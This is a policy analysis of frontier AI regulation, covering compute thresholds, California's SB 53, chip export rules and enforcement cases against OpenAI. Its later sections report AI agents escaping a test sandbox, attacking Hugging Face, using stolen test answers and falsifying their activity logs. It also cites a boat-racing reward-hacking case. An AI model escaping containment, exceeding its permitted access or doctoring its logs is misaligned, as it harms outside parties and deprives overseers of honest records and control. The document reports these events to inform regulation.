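President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that the threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, and that both thresholds applied until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition. In September 2024 the department proposed that companies report every quarter on any such training they were doing or planned to do within six months. A company would have violated the rule by failing to report a run, whether or not the model was dangerous. An investigator could have proved the violation by comparing the company's reports with its training plans and cloud contracts. The department had not finished the rule when President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

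The EU AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing it, or of learning that a model will cross it, and the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't. To prove a violation, the Commission needs evidence of how much compute the developer used and when it knew the model had crossed or would cross the threshold. The developer holds nearly all of this evidence, although the Commission can demand documents. The act presumes that a model above the threshold poses "systemic risk", but the developer can argue that its model is an exception, much as Bystranowski and Mungan would let an official explain a gift. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

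California's SB 53 does not require developers to report compute. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The law applies as soon as a developer starts training a model that it intends to take past that threshold. A developer then violates the law by failing to do something else, such as publish a report on the model. If a developer publishes nothing and says that its model used only 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, the attorney general must prove how much compute it used before the missing report counts as a violation. A seemingly easy case could therefore begin with a technical dispute over evidence that the developer holds.

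According to ARI (2026), an advocacy group, three American states had passed laws on frontier safety frameworks by August 2026, and the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. A published compute threshold is fairer to developers than unspecified criteria, because they can calculate in advance whether the law will apply to them.

However, crossing a threshold does not show that a developer is careless, and a reckless developer can report its compute on time just as a careful one can. The reports are useful mainly for identifying which developers the government should examine.

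### Capable models below the thresholds

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, and compute keeps getting cheaper. LawAI gives the example of a basic image classifier with 93% accuracy, which cost $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Over time, a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations therefore covers more ordinary companies, because more of them can afford that much compute. It also misses more dangerous models, because developers can build them with fewer operations.

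DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, rivalled leading American models of the time on many tests. It had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a third of the EU threshold and about 3% of California's. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b for anyone to download, and said training had taken 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. Even if the chips had run at their top speed for standard 16-bit arithmetic, the total would be about 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Yet on standard reasoning tests the model came close to o4-mini, which OpenAI had launched commercially four months earlier.

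The two models show how far capability had already diverged from the legal compute thresholds. Neither was found to be catastrophically dangerous, and both are old by the standards of late 2026.

Developers can also improve a model's answers by spending compute after training. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers and does better on many tasks when it has longer to think. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a smaller version, o1-mini, could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A company can also run hundreds of small models together on one task. The combined system may be more dangerous than a single large model, but a training-compute threshold does not measure this.

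Distillation creates another gap. A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a more capable "teacher", and the student gains much of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the cost. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for V3. Casper and colleagues object that this figure left out the cost of R1, V3's teacher. To close the gap, New York's original bill covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the new model's compute cost more than $5 million.

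### Disputes over what to count

Suppose a developer trains a model with 300 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Reinforcement learning adds 0.7 × 10²⁵. Some of the training text came from another of the developer's models, which has a trillion active parameters and generated five trillion tokens. At about two operations per parameter per token, this took 1.0 × 10²⁵. The developer also used 1.5 × 10²⁵ on versions of the model that it abandoned. California's definition clearly includes the training run and the reinforcement learning, which total 7.9 × 10²⁵. Adding the text generation and the abandoned versions brings the total to 1.04 × 10²⁶, so whether the law covers the model depends on whether those two count, and the definition mentions neither.

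The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has recommended counting only the end-to-end training run, without repeated computations or discarded versions. Casper and colleagues think this would let developers move much of their work into exempt categories. They would count everything the developer spends on a project, including data generation and teacher models. They would exempt open models and datasets that the developer got free from others, since anyone can use those and the compute used to make them is often impossible to trace. But a developer could exploit that exemption by publishing a half-finished model and then building on it as an exempt open model, so regulators might still count anything the same developer had released within the previous six months.

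Casper and colleagues would also exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests. Otherwise a developer just below the threshold could stay there by doing less safety training. Developers could abuse the exemption by describing ordinary improvements as safety work, so Casper and colleagues would require an itemised report that justifies each estimate and exemption and that auditors can check. They would also set a separate threshold for cost, to catch developers who replace computation with expensive human-written data.

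An itemised report would work somewhat like a ship's oil record book, because a regulator could compare each entry with cloud bills, chip logs and the dates of training runs. But a false entry would show only that the developer had hidden its compute, and a careful company might also do that to avoid regulation or protect trade secrets.

Ball and Ramakrishnan raise two questions that will get harder. They ask how a law should treat a model that keeps learning after release, when running it and training it become the same activity. They also ask what happens when a regulated model discovers a more efficient design and its developer uses that design to train a successor below the threshold. Legislators could answer both, but different states might answer differently, and each answer would give developers a new rule to plan around.

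### Rules that outlive their measures

LawAI calls this kind of failure "governance misspecification", which occurs when a legal rule relies on a proxy that does not serve, or no longer serves, the rule's purpose. The name comes from AI research. In 2016 OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, expecting it to try to win. Instead, the system learned to score more by circling endlessly to collect bonuses, while crashing into other boats and catching fire.

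A proxy can be imperfect and still useful. Drivers and police can apply a speed limit of 55 miles per hour far more easily than an instruction to drive safely, even though some fast driving is safe and some slow driving is dangerous. However, measures of computing power go out of date quickly, while road speeds mean much the same from one decade to the next.

American export controls illustrate the problem. In the 1990s the government restricted exports of supercomputers, which other countries could use to design missiles and nuclear weapons. In 1991 it defined them as machines that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. Ordinary computers soon became that fast, and the government raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and, after three changes in 2000 alone, 85,000 million. By then, buyers could link many unrestricted machines into clusters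 that outperformed most supercomputers. No limit on a single machine could prevent this, yet the measure stayed in force until 2006.

Nvidia worked around a later rule more deliberately. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that combined high computing speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with connections slow enough to meet the limit. There was no violation to prosecute, but customers could still train advanced models on these chips, as DeepSeek did when it trained V3 on H800s.

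A year after the first rule, the department restricted those chips too, and it waived the usual 30-day wait before the change took effect. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if companies redesigned a chip around the limit to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Most American regulators cannot act that fast, because they usually have to publish a proposal and consider public comments first. LawAI recommends frequent reviews and a statement of purpose in the law, so that a court can read an ambiguous definition in light of the danger the law was meant to address. Such a statement might help with a developer that splits one training run between two subsidiaries, but it would not have stopped the H800, whose specifications were plainly within the limit.

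### Using compute as a first filter

Some supporters of thresholds never claimed that danger begins at 10²⁶ operations. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a registration scheme that Hadfield proposed with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in 2023. They suggested an initial threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available, because the government knew least about models beyond that point. A developer would confidentially disclose the model's compute, data, size, tests and known risks, and could be penalised for fraud or incomplete answers. It would not have to meet any safety standard.

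Business customers would have to check that a model was registered before using it, as employers check that a new worker has the right to work. This would make the violation much easier to prove, since an inspector could compare a customer's contract with the register. The government could also suspend a dangerous model's registration, which would quickly stop lawful sales. But a developer that used an unregistered model only internally would have no customers to check its registration.

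Somebody must update the filter so that it keeps selecting the right models. Casper and colleagues suggest reviewing standards every three or six months. Under California's SB 53, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered, but it can only make recommendations to the legislature. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer, but legislators removed that power in response to opposition. They also removed models below the compute threshold from the bill. SB 1047, a vetoed 2024 bill, would have gone further and let a new state agency set the compute threshold from 2027, according to the same committee's analysis of that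 bill.

Updating a compute threshold works best when compute is a sound proxy and only the threshold is out of date. It can't help much if training compute becomes a poor guide to capability wherever the threshold is set.

### Regulating the developer instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate the large companies that build frontier models. In their illustrative wording, the law would apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. Companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, and a legislator can understand a research budget more easily than an account of synthetic data. The high threshold would also exempt start-ups.

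The law could then cover risks that do not come from any one model, such as weak protection against spies or a secret decision to abolish an internal safety committee. It would not have to define a "new" model, which is difficult when developers constantly adjust and combine old ones. Instead, a company could report regularly on any dangerous capabilities it had found, and report major decisions in between. Ball and Ramakrishnan reject the idea of regulating models once they show dangerous properties, because developers would then have a reason not to look for those properties. This is a strong argument for a trigger that does not depend on a model's dangerous properties, whether compute or spending.

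A developer might try to divide its spending among several companies to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one in areas such as banking and bankruptcy, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few firms. They admit that they have no very good answer to the problem of dangerous models from smaller developers. A company that could build a successor to DeepSeek-V3 as cheaply as the original might never come near the limit.

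Spending is still a proxy, but it is probably a better one for deciding who must report, because accountants already audit it and nobody routinely audits training compute. Spending is no better as evidence of recklessness, since a company can spend $2 billion carefully. California already combines the two approaches by reserving its heaviest duties for developers that cross the compute threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this general kind of mixed approach a sensible intermediate step. According to an article in Lawfare, the executive branch is also considering a self-regulatory body whose rules would bind every frontier developer.

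### When the transaction is the offence

Export law can punish the supply of computing power before anyone trains a model. Since November 2023, American rules have required a licence to export advanced AI chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to an office elsewhere, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But the company could rent the same chips over the internet. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this gap to a 2009 opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, concluded that cloud computing was not an export.

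BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, narrows the gap. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. A data centre that starts serving such customers later also needs a licence. Centres already serving them have 90 days to obtain one or "face future export restrictions".

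Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which are about as fast, using about 2.8 million chip-hours. A customer renting 750 such chips would stay under the limit and could still train a model like V3 in about five months. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take the same customer more than ten years.

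To prove a violation, BIS has to establish how much computing power the data centre provides, who owns the customer, and what the supplier knew. It can check its own files for a licence. It does not have to show that the customer trained a dangerous model, or any model. The supplier's knowledge is likely to be the hardest to prove, although export law also counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge. Under the rule, suppliers should investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners, so a missing or careless check could become evidence against them.

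The customer can hide its ownership behind a company in another country. BIS has partly anticipated this by requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion, with an exception for American-owned companies. Operators might also try to divide a large customer's work between data centres, but the rule adds together the computing power of linked sites, so they would have to give up the connections that make it easy to train one model across several of them. The exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, is another weakness because chips bought for recommendations can also train language models. An inspector would have to check what the customer was running.

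The same rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government had never enforced. The Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of the trained parameters of some models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The government has dropped this control on finished models while tightening its control on the chips that produce them. Chips are easier to count than copies of a file, and the government makes licensing decisions before training begins.

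The remote-access rule is more open about whom it targets than the China Initiative was, because it names the countries it covers and applies to companies according to their headquarters. But it treats a careful Chinese developer like a reckless one, so neither gains anything under the rule by improving its safety testing. The rule can reduce the danger only by limiting their computing power. That limit also gives developers more reason to find ways to train capable models with less compute, which would make the thresholds in Europe and California less reliable.

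## California's frontier AI law and the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

California's SB 53 uses the threshold of 10²⁶ operations only to decide which developers it covers. Those developers must publish safety promises, keep them, tell the truth about them and report serious incidents. The state can fine a large developer for breaking a promise even if nobody was harmed. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Within six weeks, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating it.

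### What developers must do

According to the law's text in AGORA, a database of AI laws, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides whether a model is dangerously capable, what safeguards it applies if so, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The law does not set a standard for any of these subjects. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

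The framework concerns "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades control.

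A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework, but reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. It has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

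Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law without facing this fine. The law also has no rule for counting violations. If a developer sells a model for 100 days without a promised safeguard, the maximum could be $1 million or $100 million. The Fifth Circuit left a similar question open in a case where a tanker made eight port calls with a false oil record book.

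Proving any of this requires information from inside the company. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

The law therefore protects whistleblowers whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If one of these employees shows that reporting a violation probably contributed to being fired, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. SB 53 also offers no reward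 like the one that encourages ships' crews to report illegal dumping, although an engineer who leaves a frontier developer may give up far more money than a sailor does.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, tried to regulate the danger more directly. It would have required developers to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Developers would also have had to hire outside auditors every year and keep the ability to shut their models down. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted liability for developers among the bill's most controversial provisions. A lawsuit over that liability would probably have raised the questions of fault and causation that make the harm itself hard to prove.

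Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he warned that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". The law he signed a year later has the same limitation because it covers only models trained with enormous amounts of compute.

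Legislators weakened SB 53 before they passed it. California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis prepared for the final votes, lists the late amendments, which include these:

| Subject | Before the amendments | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue of a "large" developer | Above $100 million | Above $500 million |
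| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Reportable incidents | Some categories included events without harm | Those categories require actual harm |
| False statements | No good-faith exception | Exempt if reasonable and in good faith |
| Contractors who blow the whistle | Protected | Not protected |

Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Three business groups still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. They called a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" excessive and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation. They also argued that a developer might not know all the facts about an incident within 15 days.

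Their last point is weak, because an initial report needs only a short description and the developer can amend it later. They had a better case for a correction period, at least for honest mistakes. A developer that leaves one required heading out of its framework and adds it a week later has put nobody at risk. But the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, so a court could impose a very small one for this.

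Anthropic supported the bill, saying that its requirements would formalise what Anthropic and many competitors already did. It also said that without the requirements, developers might cut back their safety programmes to compete.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. In its safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI said this was the first launch it was treating as "High" for cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A model has High capability if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three hacking tests. OpenAI said the tests could not prove the model had reached the High level, but it could not rule this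 out and was taking precautions.

Under the framework, OpenAI must add safeguards before releasing a high-risk model, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI added safeguards against people who might use the model to attack others. The dispute was about other safeguards, meant to stop the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said that the High rating also required these and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

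OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said it had clarified the intended meaning in the system card. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combined High cybersecurity capability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it.

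Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. It also doubted the claim about autonomy, because an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts.

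The facts that make a proxy violation easy to prove were mostly public. OpenAI had announced the release and the rating, and it defended the missing safeguards as unnecessary. The attorney general would still have had to persuade a judge that the framework required those safeguards. If the judge accepted OpenAI's reading, the state would have had to prove that the model could operate independently for long periods, which would have turned a case about a broken promise into a dispute between expert witnesses over the model's abilities.

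Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and a judge could treat a safety framework the same way. That would give developers a reason to write clearly. But SB 53 contains no such rule, and judges tend to give a narrow reading to laws that impose penalties.

The good-faith exception might also protect OpenAI's statement that it had complied, if its reading was reasonable. The exception would not excuse a failure to follow the framework, because it applies only to statements. The attorney general would therefore have a stronger case over the missing safeguards than over OpenAI's statement about them.

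Even a clear victory for the state might not deter a developer. Suppose adding the safeguards would delay a release by a month and cost $20 million in sales. A 50% chance of a $1 million penalty would cost the developer only $500,000 on average. Bad publicity or a court order could cost more, but the Midas Project had already attracted publicity without the state's help. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Nolan that a breach would be "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of developers.

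The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI that summer, but it concerned an attack by OpenAI's models on another company. California also sued OpenAI in 2026 over misleading safety claims and public nuisance.

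### Why the Hugging Face attack apparently did not have to be reported

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal hacking test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many people would expect a law on AI safety incidents to cover this. A California State Senate press release on SB 53 had even given "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what developers would have to report. But the enacted law recognises only four kinds of critical safety incident:

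- Somebody gains access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), changes them or steals them without permission, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

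The attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so the first three do not apply. (A thief could also steal a frontier model's weights without the theft being reportable, as long as nobody was hurt.) *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines each condition of the fourth.

Arnold and Llerena think the models may have used deceptive techniques, since they got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. But the models may have used every available means to solve the task without trying to hide what they were doing. Arnold and Llerena also think the exception for evaluations arguably does not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. KQED reads the exception more broadly and reports that the law expressly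 excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the text better, because the exception covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer.

Materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest requirement to meet. They point out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the possible damage, and that this attack fell far short of killing 50 people or destroying $1 billion of property. The attorney general could reply that the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, which is what these models did. But the state would still have to connect the escape to a possible disaster on that scale.

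On August 10, a senior official of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Later that month METR, which investigated with OpenAI's permission, reported that the models had falsified parts of their own activity logs. This finding makes it much easier to argue that the models were deceptive, but it does not settle the question of catastrophic risk.

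Failing to report is supposed to be easier to prove than danger. But here, the attorney general would have to prove deception and increased danger to show that OpenAI broke the law by not reporting. Arnold and Llerena make the related objection that a report should help the government find out whether an incident was dangerous, so the duty to report should not depend on already knowing the answer.

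The state might not have learned much from a mandatory report. The report only has to include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. The state would not have learned how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the models had, or when OpenAI noticed. The reports are also exempt from public records requests, although the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries every year from January 1, 2027.

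So far, the public has learned about such incidents mainly because companies chose to disclose them. KQED noted in July that other developers might also have had incidents, even though they had reported none. Meta later disclosed some, and Reuters linked OpenAI to an undisclosed May incident in which its agents had hijacked a German website. Arnold and Llerena warn that under a voluntary system, companies that disclose incidents face more scrutiny than those that hide them.

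They would require reports of unexpected behaviour, advanced biological or hacking abilities, and security failures, even when nobody has been hurt. Wider reporting could lead companies to file many trivial reports, as banks did with the US Treasury. To limit the burden, they suggest periodic reports for less urgent events and would let companies combine and anonymise some reports. Like Ball and Ramakrishnan, they worry that developers will avoid looking for danger, so they want minimum requirements for any risk assessment that triggers a report.

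### Whether the law rewards vaguer promises

Fining developers for breaking their frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises that outside experts will test every high-risk model for 30 days before release, and another promises "appropriate external testing where feasible". If both then allow ten days of testing, the first has clearly violated SB 53 and the second probably hasn't. The first can avoid another violation by copying the second's wording, which would be another case of distortion.

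The law limits this by making it a violation to omit a required subject from a framework, and by requiring a developer that weakens a promise to publish its reasons within 30 days. But the deadline appears to let a developer change its framework, release a model the next day and explain the change weeks later. A framework can also mention all ten required subjects without committing the developer to anything a court could enforce.

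The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, assesses nine leading AI companies twice a year. According to KQED, the institute found in its most recent index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels.

This does not show that SB 53 caused the change. In April 2025, five months before Newsom signed the law, OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. So competition was a reason to loosen commitments even when breaking them carried no fine. When Anthropic supported SB 53, it predicted this pressure but expected the law to reduce it.

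OpenAI's treatment of GPT-5.3-Codex is evidence on both sides. OpenAI gave the model a High rating without waiting for proof that it deserved one, though a company trying only to minimise its legal duties could have waited. But OpenAI then took the rating to require less than critics thought the framework demanded. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, then asked California to strengthen it in August 2026. One expert told the magazine that a stronger law might also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors.

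A better test would compare specific promises in each company's frameworks before and after January 2026, and check whether companies the law doesn't cover loosened theirs as much. If only the covered companies loosened their promises, the fines would be a more likely cause than competition.

### The case for collecting evidence first

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment, gives the best defence of SB 53. It argues that governments that regulate AI too early may lock in rules that do not work, while those that wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later rules. Companies design their own safety practices, since they have most of the expertise, and disclose the evidence behind them so that public bodies can check it.

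On this view, the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was useful even if it never led to a fine. It showed legislators that a company's own wording can be too unclear to enforce, and that OpenAI had no definitive test for an ability that its safeguards depended on. The Hugging Face attack showed them that their definition of an incident was too narrow. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

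The argument is weaker on verification. OpenAI had published safety reports on its models before SB 53 required them, and the evidence about the attack came from voluntary disclosures. METR's investigators had agreed not to examine OpenAI's security failures or how well it responded to them. If no developer has had a reportable incident, the state's first annual summary will contain very little. *Trust but Verify* says that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Several of its contributors have since taken jobs with Anthropic, OpenAI or the Office of Emergency Services, so they now have an interest in how the law works out.

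### New York, Illinois and the next California bill

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws with the same definition of a critical safety incident, according to Arnold and Llerena, so all three states have the same gap. New York's 72-hour deadline gets reports to the state sooner, but it doesn't cover incidents outside the definition. Its maximum penalty for repeat violations is higher, at $3 million, but still small for a frontier developer. More importantly, New York's regulators can write detailed rules themselves (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026), while California's can only recommend new definitions to the legislature.

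Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, requires an independent third party to audit developers' safety practices, a provision that California dropped. No other American jurisdiction required such audits at the time, according to Dunne (2026). An auditor can look at records that the attorney general would otherwise see only after a tip or a lawsuit, but will have little to object to if the developer's framework is vague.

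California began moving in the same direction that autumn. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two new laws on auditing. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither requires developers to be audited. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that on September 18 Newsom also ordered state agencies to recommend tougher measures, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

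*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the results in November. Under the recommendations, the state would set baseline standards instead of leaving this to companies, and would require independent testing throughout a model's development. Developers would have to report more kinds of incident, and the state could order an emergency shutdown.

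On December 7, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill that would put several of these ideas into law. Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026) says the bill would extend incident reporting to the past summer's loss-of-control incidents and shorten the deadline to 24 hours, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Its heaviest duties would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed a similar trigger with a much higher threshold. Developers would also have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally, and they could not escape this duty by writing a vaguer framework.

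## California's 2026 suit against OpenAI over misleading safety claims and public nuisance

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack, using two much older laws rather than waiting for a broader reporting law. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, which would be a proxy violation. He also addresses the core harm, alleging that the way OpenAI tests its models endangers the public and asking the court to stop it.

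A day after the filing, no court had ruled on either claim and OpenAI had not answered either in court, according to *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of BBC and Guardian reports.

### The attack and the subpoenas

The experimental OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running as agents, which can carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Hundreds of them left the test environment, and the attack lasted about two and a half days. According to further state figures in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), about 700 agents took part in the attack and made roughly 17,600 moves against the platform. OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21.

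Other states soon complained that OpenAI had said too little. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced a joint demand by 15 states. The Iowa Attorney General's Office accused the company of downplaying the breach and describing it vaguely. Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on September 30.

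Bonta sued 47 days later. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state alleges the company refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI told the BBC it had been transparent and responsive. A judge can settle much of this dispute by comparing what the state asked for with what OpenAI handed over. Bonta could have just asked a court to enforce the subpoenas, but a lawsuit also lets his lawyers question OpenAI's employees under oath about the company's safety claims.

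The most widely quoted figure in the complaint came from OpenAI, which the state says "recently admitted" to having lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta's press release put the figure at "at least 80", and The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes him citing "80 known incidents". Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, said that most of the cases the company had identified were of low severity and had little or no impact. Both sides could be right, because the total means little without knowing what OpenAI counted as losing control and how many tests it ran. Eighty agents that each opened a forbidden web page would be a much smaller problem than 80 attacks like the one in July.

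### The claim about misleading statements

California's unfair competition law forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. To prove a fraudulent practice, the attorney general has to show only that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive reasonable members of the public. This is much easier to prove than ordinary fraud because he does not have to show that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, that anyone relied on the statements or that anyone lost money.

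The state alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in sandboxes (isolated computer environments) strong enough to hold them. According to the complaint, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped in the weeks before the attack. It learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Headwaters Wire reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous, robust monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework called for.

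The monitoring allegation is the closest parallel in the case to a false oil record book. If OpenAI promised continuous monitoring and its computer logs show that some test runs had none, the state can prove that OpenAI did not do what it promised without showing that the runs were dangerous. Proving that the monitoring was not "robust" would be harder, because the two sides would need expert witnesses to argue about what counts as robust.

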